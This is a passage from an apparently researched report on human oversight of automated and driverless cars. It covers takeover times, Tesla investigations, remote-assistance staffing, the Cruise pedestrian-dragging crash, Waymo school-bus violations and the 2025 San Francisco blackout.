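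Takeover time does not measure understanding either. Many experimenters stop timing when the steering wheel has turned two degrees or the brake pedal has moved a tenth of its travel. A startled driver can do either before she knows what is in the next lane. Several studies found that drivers given little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. On Air France 447, the copilot took the controls almost at once and then pulled the nose up. A short takeover time may mean only that the driver acted before the end of $t_{\text{understand}}$ in the inequality for intervention.

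Earlier reviews, which Zhang and colleagues summarise, suggested that a fully distracted driver needed at least 7 seconds to take over and that 10 seconds seemed adequate. At 100 km/h, a car travels 278 metres in 10 seconds. The lidar on Uber's test car had a range of just over 100 metres, and its radar reached 180 metres. Newer sensors have a longer range, but a hill or a lorry can still block the view. A Level 3 car therefore has to brake or steer for sudden obstacles itself and reserve takeover requests for predictable limits, such as the end of a motorway.

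### Tesla's investigations and lawsuits

Tesla's Autopilot, introduced in 2015, and its more capable successor, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), are both Level 2 systems. Their names suggest more capability than a driver can safely rely on. The NTSB found that driver inattention and overreliance on automation were part of the probable cause of crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways to detect whether a driver was engaged.

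The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in August 2021 after a series of collisions with parked emergency vehicles. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Judging by the takeover experiments, that is plenty of time for a driver who is watching the road. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired permissive controls with a weak system for keeping drivers engaged.

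In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States and sent them a software update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars had continued to crash. In October 2025, it also began investigating reports that Full Self-Driving had run red lights and broken other traffic laws.

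Courts have divided the blame in different ways. In 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light in California and killed two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022, and Newsday describes the case as probably the first felony prosecution of someone using a partly automated system. Also in 2019, another Tesla crashed in Florida while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone, killing a woman who was standing beside a parked car. In August 2025, a federal jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the driver and a third to Tesla, and ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

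### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

Tesla regularly publishes figures in which cars using its driver assistance travel much farther between crashes than the average American car. The comparison is weak because people use these systems mainly on safer roads.

Suppose a car has 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, whether or not the automation is on. If drivers do 90 per cent of their automated miles on motorways but only 30 per cent of their manual ones, the overall rate will be 0.65 crashes per million miles with automation and 1.55 without. The automation appears to prevent more than half of all crashes, although in this example it prevents none. Differences in the age of the cars and in what counts as a crash can distort the comparison further.

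In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and its sister organisation examined crash and insurance data for BMW and Nissan cars. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those already prevented by features such as emergency braking. The IIHS president compared partial automation to heated seats, describing it as a convenience rather than a safety technology.

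Emergency braking leaves the driver in control and acts only when she fails to, much as Fitts and colleagues had recommended for air traffic control. Level 2 automation reverses these roles, so the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches and steps in when it fails. Level 2 automation may still have a modest safety benefit, since the insurance data cannot always show whether it was on when a car crashed.

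### Checking that the driver is watching

The oldest way to check on a driver is to measure whether she turns the steering wheel slightly from time to time. This shows that a hand is on the wheel, but she may be reading a message. A camera that tracks her head and eyes gives better evidence of her attention.

In March 2024, IIHS rated 14 partly automated systems on their safeguards, including how they monitored drivers and what they did if a driver ignored warnings. It rated one acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. Some systems let drivers look away or take their hands off the wheel for too long, and others kept working even if the driver's seat belt was unfastened.

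Drivers also adapt to the checks. In another IIHS study, 14 people who had not used Autopilot before drove a Tesla for a month. They received nearly 3,900 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with the system on. Over time, they responded to the warnings faster but also did other things more often while the car was driving. They had apparently learned how much attention the system required.

After Tempe, Uber fitted its test cars with a camera that sounded a chime if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. The company also brought back the second employee and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. These measures were much stronger than a chime alone, because a person outside the car would learn of repeated lapses and could act on them. Private owners have no supervisor, so manufacturers have to rely on consequences the car can impose,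 such as locking the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

Even good monitoring cannot show that a driver understands what she sees. She may be looking at the road but thinking about something else, much as pilots' minds wandered in Casner's simulator study. A camera would probably have detected Vasquez's long downward glances, but it would help less with a driver who stares straight ahead and expects the car to brake.

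### Level 3 cars and monitors in robotaxis

At Level 3, the driver no longer has to watch the road, but the manufacturer is responsible for what the car does while nobody is watching. Companies have therefore offered it only under narrow conditions. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada. It worked on selected motorways, at first only in slow, dense traffic. The company later raised the maximum speed in Germany to 95 km/h. In 2024, BMW introduced a system that works at speeds up to 60 km/h.

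Neither system sold widely. In early 2026, Mercedes-Benz left Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class, and BMW was reported to be dropping its own system from the revised 7 Series. The cost was high for a system that drivers could use only on certain roads and in good weather. China, however, approved two Level 3 models in December 2025 for limited use on designated roads. General Motors has announced a car for 2028 that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. Level 3 is still rare in 2026, and the law requires nearly all drivers who own a partly automated car to supervise it.

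A second group of supervisors sits in robotaxis, driverless taxis that companies are still testing or have only recently put into service. Their job resembles Vasquez's, but what they can do depends on where they sit. Someone behind the wheel can steer around a hazard. When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat on most trips, with a way to stop the car but no steering wheel or pedals. Stopping prevents many collisions, but it does not help if the car has already stopped on a railway crossing.

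Tesla began carrying some passengers in Austin without an employee on board in January 2026. It kept a person in the driver's seat in the San Francisco Bay Area, where it did not have permission to run driverless cars. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, already ran its commercial service with nobody in the front seats.

Companies usually remove these monitors once serious mistakes are rare, which is also when a monitor is least likely to be paying attention. A company that had few interventions in the previous month therefore needs to know whether the car made few mistakes or the monitor missed some. It can find out by checking recordings of ordinary trips, including those on which the monitor reported nothing.

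## Driverless cars and their remote staff, from 2020

A monitor in the front seat is present for the whole trip, even if she does not always watch the road. Without her, the car has to get help over a mobile network, often from someone who was helping another car a minute earlier. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020. Waymo and its competitors employ people who help their cars remotely.

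Remote staff may do three different jobs. In remote assistance, a person gives the car information or advice while the car keeps control. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates the car directly. In emergency response, the person deals with people around the car after a crash or breakdown, for instance by calling an ambulance or talking to the police. A remote driver needs an almost live picture, whereas someone giving advice can often take ten seconds while the car waits.

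### One request from start to finish

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote staff to seven American companies, including Aurora, which runs driverless lorries. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, compared the company's remote specialists with the dispatchers who advise human lorry drivers. Waymo rejected a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because a dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish. Waymo's agents wait in a pool until a car's software sends a request, and do not watch any particular car.

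In an example from Motional's letter, a robotaxi reaches a pick-up area with unusual traffic controls. It stops and sends a request with a description of the situation and a proposed plan. An agent in Las Vegas views the scene through the car's outside cameras and sensors and can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two consecutive lane changes to get round a blocked area. The software then checks the surroundings again and carries out the manoeuvre only if it finds it safe. If the agent cannot solve the problem, the car stays where it is, and Motional may send somebody to it.

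Other companies' systems work similarly. Zoox's staff can also see what the software has detected and what actions it has planned. Waymo's agents handle requests that range from simple checks of whether the car is empty or clean to more complicated requests for a path around an obstacle. Agents must pass a test for each kind of request before they handle it.

The car does not have to follow the advice at once, or at all. In a case that Waymo described to Markey, an agent suggested a path, but the software had detected a cyclist about to enter it, so the car waited. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make room, then rejoined the road at the agent's suggestion. Waymo also says that its software often sends a request when it could proceed without help, and resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

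This arrangement avoids the problem Mackworth's watchers had, because nobody stares at a screen waiting for a rare fault. But it works only if the software detects when it needs help. Software that makes an error with high confidence, as it did in Uber's car in Tempe, may not send a request.

The remote agent also starts without knowing what led up to the situation. Bainbridge's operators came in early to get a feel for the plant, but a remote agent may have only a few seconds to look at a street she has never seen. Companies can make her task easier by narrowing the question she has to answer, sometimes to a yes or no.

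Researchers have only begun to study how well people understand a road from a screen. In 2021, the psychologist Clare Mutzenich and three colleagues showed ten people eight video clips of driving on four types of road. When each clip stopped, the participants described what they had seen, what was happening and what might happen next. Their answers can help a designer decide what a remote display should include, but ten people are too few to show how often an agent would miss something important. The participants had also watched the car approach the scene, which an agent who connects to a stopped car would not have done.

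### Driving from a distance

Of the seven companies, only Tesla told Markey that its staff may drive a car remotely. Tesla describes this as a last resort. An operator can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph (16 km/h). The software checks the connection quality first and limits the car's acceleration. Tesla's operators can also move a car slightly forwards or backwards, restart its systems and change its destination. The company says remote driving lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or one of its own field staff.

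Waymo says it has never used remote driving, but it has built a tool that comes close. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained agent can prompt it to move forward at 2 mph with the steering at a fixed angle. At that speed, the car needs about 22 seconds to move 20 metres, which is a long time to be in the way of fast traffic but better than staying in the lane. Waymo said in February 2026 that nobody had used the tool outside training.

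Delay matters much more for this work than for giving advice. If the picture and the operator's command together take 0.38 seconds to travel, a car at 10 mph moves 1.7 metres, and one at 30 mph moves 5.1 metres, before even an instant reaction could have an effect. The operator's reaction time adds to these distances.

In 2019, Stefan Neumeier and colleagues tested remote driving with 28 people in a simulator. A delay of about 300 milliseconds was enough to make their driving worse, but a varying delay did not consistently do so. Tesla's speed limit lets its operators move and wait, as Ferrell's operators did in the 1960s, if the surrounding traffic gives them time. Tesla did not tell Markey how long its delay is.

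### When the car has hit somebody

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The driver fled. The Cruise car braked but also hit her, and stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it, at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

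Cruise's engineers had made pulling over the minimal risk condition after some kinds of collision, because a car that stops in a traffic lane can cause another crash. The software had misclassified this collision as a side impact and lost track of the woman, although one camera still captured her legs.

No remote worker ordered the car to move, and none could realistically have stopped it. At the top speed it reached, the car would have covered 20 feet in less than two seconds, so the manoeuvre probably lasted only a few seconds. About three minutes after the crash, the car sent Cruise's remote centre a 14-second video that showed the collision but ended before the dragging. In the inequality for intervention, $t_{\text{cue}}$ alone was far longer than $T_{\text{harm}}$, so a quicker connection would not have helped much. The car needed a rule to stay still until it had established that nobody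 was underneath. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how the software responded to a collision.

The incomplete video may explain why Cruise's staff misjudged the crash that night, but not what the company did next. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met California's vehicle regulator the following afternoon. In meetings with officials that day, Cruise tried to show the full video but did not mention the dragging, and poor internet connections may have kept some officials from seeing it. The law firm blamed bad judgement and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, and found no evidence that staff had set out to mislead officials.

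California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for filing incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false one. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis that December.

Waymo's staff faced an easier case in January 2026, when one of its cars hit a child who had run into the road near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car stopped in its lane, and the child got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries. According to NTSB investigators, a remote agent in Novi, Michigan, called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Calling first was safer because somebody could look for injured people before the car moved.

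Waymo told Markey that an alert should reach its staff about 100 milliseconds after a collision, but that the software will pull over with or without their confirmation. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump on a fast road. After a collision with a pedestrian, it is safe only if the software can tell where the pedestrian is, which Cruise's software could not do.

Waymo gives collisions and other emergencies to a separate Event Response Team, whose members all work in the United States. They talk to police and passengers, collect data for official reports and arrange towing. Over the weekend of 28 February 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports that a police officer got in and drove the car away. An officer who is already there and knows how to take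 control can move a car faster than a distant agent who first has to work out what is going on, but an officer at a mass shooting probably has more urgent things to do.

### What the companies disclosed

In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey compared the seven companies using their letters and later correspondence. The delays in the table are the times to send information one way between the car and the remote worker, and do not include the time the worker needs to think.

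| Company | What remote staff may do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 100–140 milliseconds; 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | Nevada | 300 milliseconds to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 milliseconds |
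| Tesla | Advise, change the path and, as a last resort, drive at up to 10 mph | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise; move a stopped car at 2 mph in rare cases | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Median of 150 milliseconds from the United States and 250 from abroad |
| Zoox | Advise | United States | 333 milliseconds at worst |

Markey's office singled out Waymo for criticism because it employs about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. It also argued that greater distance makes advice less reliable. The distance does add delay, but only 100 milliseconds, whereas the agent takes seconds to respond. A car at 25 mph travels 1.1 metres in the extra 100 milliseconds, and the delay adds no distance if the car is stopped. Markey's office acknowledged that nobody has established how much delay makes remote assistance,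 as opposed to remote driving, dangerous.

The point about licences is stronger, since an agent may have to interpret a sign or a police officer's gesture. Waymo says it teaches its overseas agents local road rules and tests all agents on each kind of request. That training is probably more relevant than an ordinary driving test, but outsiders cannot judge it without knowing how often agents answer wrongly. In 2025, the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's remote assistance at Waymo's request and confirmed that it followed the industry's own best practice.

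Aurora's specialists work 12-hour shifts, while May Mobility's agents work shifts of less than eight hours and must take a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes they work. Nobody has shown which schedule suits the job, and experiments on vigilance are only a rough guide because these agents respond to requests instead of watching for faults.

None of the seven companies would disclose how often its cars need help, which Markey's office regards as the best measure of the cars' independence. Waymo replied that the raw number is a poor guide to how well its software drives, since many requests are precautionary, and that the number of requests per mile has fallen. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 per cent. These are shares of the total, so if the total had grown fifteenfold, the number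 of such interactions would be the same as before.

Cruise had been more open, saying in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2 to 4 per cent of the time, or about once every four to five miles, and that it had roughly one remote worker for every 15 to 20 cars. These figures imply that a worker was busy 30 to 80 per cent of the time. The upper end of that range is above the 70 per cent at which performance fell in Cummings and Guerlain's experiment.

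Waymo's staffing figures give only a loose limit on the number of requests. In Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company said that as of 17 February 2026 it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove more than 4 million miles a week. That is about 43 vehicles per agent. If $A$ agents are on duty for all $H$ hours of the week and busy for a share $u$ of that time, and each request takes $s$ hours, a fleet that drives $M$ miles can send one request every

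$$\frac{M \times s}{A \times H \times u} \text{ miles}$$

Assuming agents are busy 70 per cent of the time, Waymo's cars would send one request every 4 miles if each takes 30 seconds to handle, and one every 16 miles if each takes two minutes. The true rate could be far lower, because Waymo also needs spare staff for busy hours and for events that affect many cars at once, such as the San Francisco power cut of December 2025.

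A more useful disclosure would separate routine checks from requests where the car's next move depended on the answer, and give the agents' error rate. May Mobility, Tesla and Waymo told Markey that they review samples of their agents' work, so they should already have some idea of that rate.

### The school buses in Austin

American drivers must generally stop when a school bus stops with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA began investigating Waymo in October 2025, after a news report about a Waymo car that had passed such a bus in Atlanta. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the notice that opened the investigation, lists only that incident, but more followed in Austin.

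Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traced the problem to a feature meant to stop the company's cars from holding up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

This is a small example of interactive complexity. The feature had been in the software for some time without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method was an ordinary update, but the combination was dangerous. Waymo corrected the software in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. In December it formally recalled the 3,067 vehicles, reporting 12 citations and no collisions. In these cases the cars drove on without advice from remote staff, who therefore had little chance to prevent the violations.

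On 12 January 2026, the car did get advice. At about 7:55 in the morning, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, gives this sequence:

1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus.
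3. The Waymo car sent a request that asked, "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another human driver passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop signs were still out, and a human driver behind it did the same.

Nobody was hurt. The NTSB has not explained the agent's answer. She may have seen a poor image, looked between flashes of the bus's lights, or assumed from the passing traffic that the bus was not loading. Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American licence and whether delay had contributed. The agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the cause, and she presumably met Waymo's requirements for its American staff.

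The case counts against all seven companies' claim to Markey that their software will not follow unsafe advice. The claim is plausible for a suggested path, because the software can check the path against what its sensors detect, as in Waymo's example with the cyclist. But when the software sends a question because it cannot interpret the scene, it has little to check the answer against.

The arithmetic shows how narrow the protection is. Let $p$ be the probability that the software gives to active signals before it sends the question, and let $e$ be the share of such questions that agents answer wrongly. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

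$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{"No"}) = \frac{p\,e}{p\,e + (1-p)(1-e)}$$

Suppose agents are wrong 2 per cent of the time. If the software initially puts the probability that the signals are active at 60 per cent, an agent's "No" lowers it to 3 per cent, and the car will probably go. If the initial probability is 99 per cent, the "No" lowers it to 67 per cent, and the car should stay. The software would therefore overrule the agent only if its initial probability was close to 100 per cent, and then it would have had little need to consult the agent.

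A better rule would consider the harm each mistake could do. Waiting behind a school bus for another half-minute does little harm, but passing one that is loading could kill a child, so even a 3 per cent risk is too high. Waymo could require a second agent to answer before the car moves. In the example, the chance of both agents being wrong would be about 1 in 1,600 if their errors were independent, but agents who see the same poor picture are likely to make the same mistake. Alternatively, the car could stay until the bus drives away, unless somebody at the scene directs it to move.

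Markey had also asked each company about incidents to which remote assistance had contributed. Motional said it had none. Waymo replied on 17 February, five weeks after its car had passed the bus, and declined to answer, citing commercial confidentiality. The NTSB published its account two weeks later. Companies that take part in NTSB investigations generally may not release information about them, but Waymo did not give Markey that reason.

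Waymo says its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. Its chief safety officer, quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, pointed out that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. The five human drivers who passed the bus on 12 January make his claim easier to believe. But Austin has far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would use violations per encounter with a stopped bus. Waymo has published only that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week across the country.

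By late January the school district had recorded 23 Waymo violations, some of them after the recall, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026). It asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and the company refused. A district official told The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning". Waymo can in principle correct every car at once, which no police force can do with human drivers. But this fixes the problem only if the engineers have found the right fault, and changing the software's priorities would not necessarily stop a remote agent from giving a wrong answer.

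In at least one more case, a Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The published accounts do not include the number of later cases that involved a remote agent.

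Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause for the January case. CBS News reported that the investigation could take 12 to 14 months, and the safety engineer Philip Koopman expected 12 to 24 months in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, so the final report is unlikely before 2027.

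## The San Francisco power cut of December 2025: many cars ask for help at once

In the school-bus case, an agent gave one car a wrong answer. A few weeks earlier, on Saturday 20 December 2025, Waymo's agents could not respond fast enough to requests from hundreds of cars in San Francisco. A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility PG&E's customers in the city, and traffic lights went dark over a wide area.

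A Waymo car treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But if the software is uncertain, the car may first ask a remote agent to confirm that it can go, then wait for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages.

### The afternoon and evening

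Waymo (2026) gave its own account of the day in a filing with the California Public Utilities Commission. Two weeks later, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) added records from the police, fire and emergency departments. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* is the source for the start of the power cut.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
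|---|---|
| About 1:09 | The power cuts begin. They peak about two hours later. |
| 2:20 | The first firefighters reach the substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic. They have to move it to make room for other crews. |
| About 3:00 | Waymo begins recalling some cars because its own facilities have lost power. Emergency dispatchers start calling its hotline for first responders. |
| About 5:00 | Requests about dark traffic lights rise well above the usual volume, and answers take longer. |
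| 5:14 | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, but a stalled Waymo car stops it on the way. City staff call Waymo at 5:28 and again at 5:55. The ambulance arrives 40 minutes late. |
| 5:32 | Dispatchers send firefighters to a fire near Grant Avenue. The first crew arrives in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocks a later one. At 5:53, a dispatcher is still on hold with Waymo. |
| 5:55 | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
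| 6:00 to 8:00 | The city receives more reports of trouble with driverless cars than at any other time that day. |

Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark traffic lights in the first few hours, but the head of the city's emergency department said problems with the cars began almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Both may be right, because the car at the substation could have stopped for another reason, such as the fire engines. If so, faster answers about traffic lights would not have prevented every delay.

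Nobody has fully explained why the requests surged at about five. In late December the sun sets in San Francisco just before five, and darkness may have made unlit signals harder to recognise, but Waymo has not said so. Its director of product told a city hearing in March 2026 only that more cars sent requests as the blackout continued into the evening.

Cars remained on the streets for a time after Waymo suspended the service. The company let passengers finish their trips, and the empty cars then had to reach a depot or a parking space, probably through more dark intersections. Waymo also said at the hearing that PG&E's estimates of when power would return had been too optimistic.

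It is unclear who prompted the suspension. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called one of Waymo's chief executives and asked for the cars' immediate removal, according to The San Francisco Standard's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout* (2025). In its filing, Waymo attributes the decision to street conditions and does not mention the call.

### How many cars stalled

At a hearing on 9 January, Waymo refused to say how many cars had stalled, calling the number a trade secret (Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026)). Three weeks later, it disclosed that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure counts stops, which averaged about two per car.

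The state counts a stop if the car stands still for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo objected that the total also includes cars held up by ordinary congestion. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so there was at most about one long stop at a dark signal for every four successful crossings. The total also counts a car that waits two minutes at a congested merge the same as one that holds up an ambulance for 40 minutes. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted.

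The city's count is much lower because it includes only reported problems. The city recorded 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one car. In seven, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. SFMTA thinks many cases went unrecorded because its staff were too busy to write reports.

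People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand, including some that had parked out of the way. Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved, but the city documented at least four incidents of first responders moving cars.

### What is known about the mobile network

Waymo says the requests reached its agents, who had too many to answer promptly. More than 96 per cent of the long stops ended with the car driving on by itself. This makes a complete loss of contact very unlikely, though it does not prove that every connection worked well.

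It is conjecture that the network failed. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated vehicles, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars could not have received any help if all wireless communication had failed, but he labelled this as speculation. In a forum thread, scoofy's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, one person said their phone had shown a signal but could not load websites for most of the day. Another replied that driverless cars usually use several mobile networks. Neither comment is evidence about Waymo's cars. The company could settle the question by publishing how many requests failed to get through and how many waited for a free agent.

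### How separate cars became tightly coupled

On an ordinary day, a Waymo car that stops to ask for help has almost no effect on another car a mile away. The power cut connected them in several ways:

| Shared resource | Ordinary day | 20 December |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Only a few traffic lights are out. | One fire darkened signals over a wide area and led to power cuts at Waymo's own facilities. |
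| Software | Cars meet unusual situations at different times. | Every car followed the same rule about uncertain signals, and many needed it at once. |
| Remote staff | An agent is usually free. | Each request delayed the ones behind it. |
| Road space | Other drivers go round a stopped car. | Stopped cars added to the congestion and blocked each other. |
| Emergency services | Crews occasionally have to move a car. | Dispatchers and crews dealt with stalled cars while calls for help were far above average. |

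Congestion probably made the overload worse, because a crowded intersection is harder to interpret than an empty one. Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, and suggested that Waymo might have to free particular cars first. If three cars are waiting in a line and an agent answers the third car's request first, that car cannot move until the two in front have gone. By then the scene has changed, so the software may send a second request. Smith thought a remote-assistance system might handle this badly if it treats each car as independent.

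The effects also reached people who had nothing to do with Waymo. Hoodline (2025) reports that Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, described "a compounding loop of unfortunate incidents" in which fires caused outages, the outages disrupted the cars, and the cars got in the way of the emergency services. The fire department received 801 calls in 24 hours, compared with an average of 507.

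Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on them, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The dispatchers knew which cars were blocking an ambulance or a fire engine, but while they were on hold they could not tell Waymo, which needed that information to decide which cars to help first.

Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during another emergency on 8 June 2025, when they called it five times without getting an effective response. SFMTA says Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message.

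### How a queue builds up

The following numbers are illustrative. They use Waymo's figure of about 70 agents on duty, which dates from February 2026. Waymo has not said how many were working during the power cut.

If each agent takes 30 seconds per request, 70 agents can answer 140 requests a minute. A fleet of 3,000 cars that each send one request an hour produces 50 a minute, so the agents are busy only 36 per cent of the time. But if 1,500 cars each send a request within five minutes, the agents can answer only 700 in that time, leaving 800 cars waiting. Answering those takes nearly six more minutes, even if no car sends another request.

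In a blackout, though, a car that gets an answer soon reaches another dark signal. Let $N$ be the number of cars in the area, $\mu$ the number of requests that the agents can answer per minute, $d$ the driving time between requests, and $s$ the time an agent takes to answer. While the agents are constantly busy, each car gets an answer once every $N/\mu$ minutes on average. Its average wait before an agent starts on its request is therefore

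$$W \approx \frac{N}{\mu} - d - s$$

If 1,500 cars each drive for 3 minutes between requests, each car waits about 7 minutes at every stop. The queue lasts until the power returns or some of the cars leave. If confusing scenes double the time per answer to 1 minute, the wait rises to more than 17 minutes.

Waymo could hire more agents, but 1,500 cars would need about 214, all of them constantly busy, because the simple fan-out formula gives seven cars per agent in this example. If the cars sent a request at only one dark signal in ten, the original 70 agents could easily handle the requests.

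The real event involved fewer cars. At 30 seconds per request, 70 agents could have answered one request from each of the 829 cars in about six minutes, but the trouble lasted for hours. This suggests that cars sent repeated requests, that answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or that fewer agents were available for this kind of request.

### Limiting simultaneous requests

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the cause looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He thought Waymo could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they had trouble. By Waymo's timeline, it suspended the service 55 minutes after requests surged. That was more than three and a half hours after crews were blocked at the substation. Koopman's criticism of the delay is fair, but software and management are hard to separate here, because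 the software contained the rule that produced the requests and managers kept that rule while the fleet grew.

Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals, which should let it respond earlier. It can also mark a region as blacked out and notify its cars. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) quotes Waymo's director of product as saying that in such an outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark signals. This makes $d$ longer in the formula and costs less than tripling the staff.

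But it also removes a human check from many cars at once. On 20 December, police officers were directing traffic by hand at some intersections, and a car that treats a dark signal as a four-way stop still has to notice the officer. In November 2026, Waymo recalled its cars partly because of problems at intersections controlled by hand, according to AutoSpies' brief report *Google Recalls Robotaxis Because They Can't Deal With Road Closures*. The recall may be unrelated to the blackout update, but blackouts make hand-controlled intersections more common.

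The update also has to reach the cars, and an earthquake might take down the mobile network as well as the power. Koopman said regulators should require proof that companies can handle that case (Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025)). Software that inferred a blackout from several dark traffic signals in a row would not need a message from headquarters.

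Another approach is to make waiting less harmful. Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard for where and how a car may stop. He says that if a car pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not, its system arguably belongs at Level 3, because it depends on prompt help. Pulling over before sending a request increases $T_{\text{harm}}$, the time before the delay hurts somebody, though it does not shorten the queue. This works only if the car can still reach the kerb and find space there.

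Waymo has also started ranking problems by urgency and given its hotline staff more training. In the example with 800 waiting cars, one of the 70 agents becomes free about every half-second, so a car blocking an ambulance could get help almost immediately if somebody answered the hotline call reporting it.

A few cars will still need a person on site. San Francisco's firefighters and police moved cars using the steering wheel and pedals. In *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), the city warned that if a whole fleet of driverless vehicles without these controls stopped, the vehicles would be much harder to clear because crews would have to tow them.

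### Other fleets that stopped in 2026

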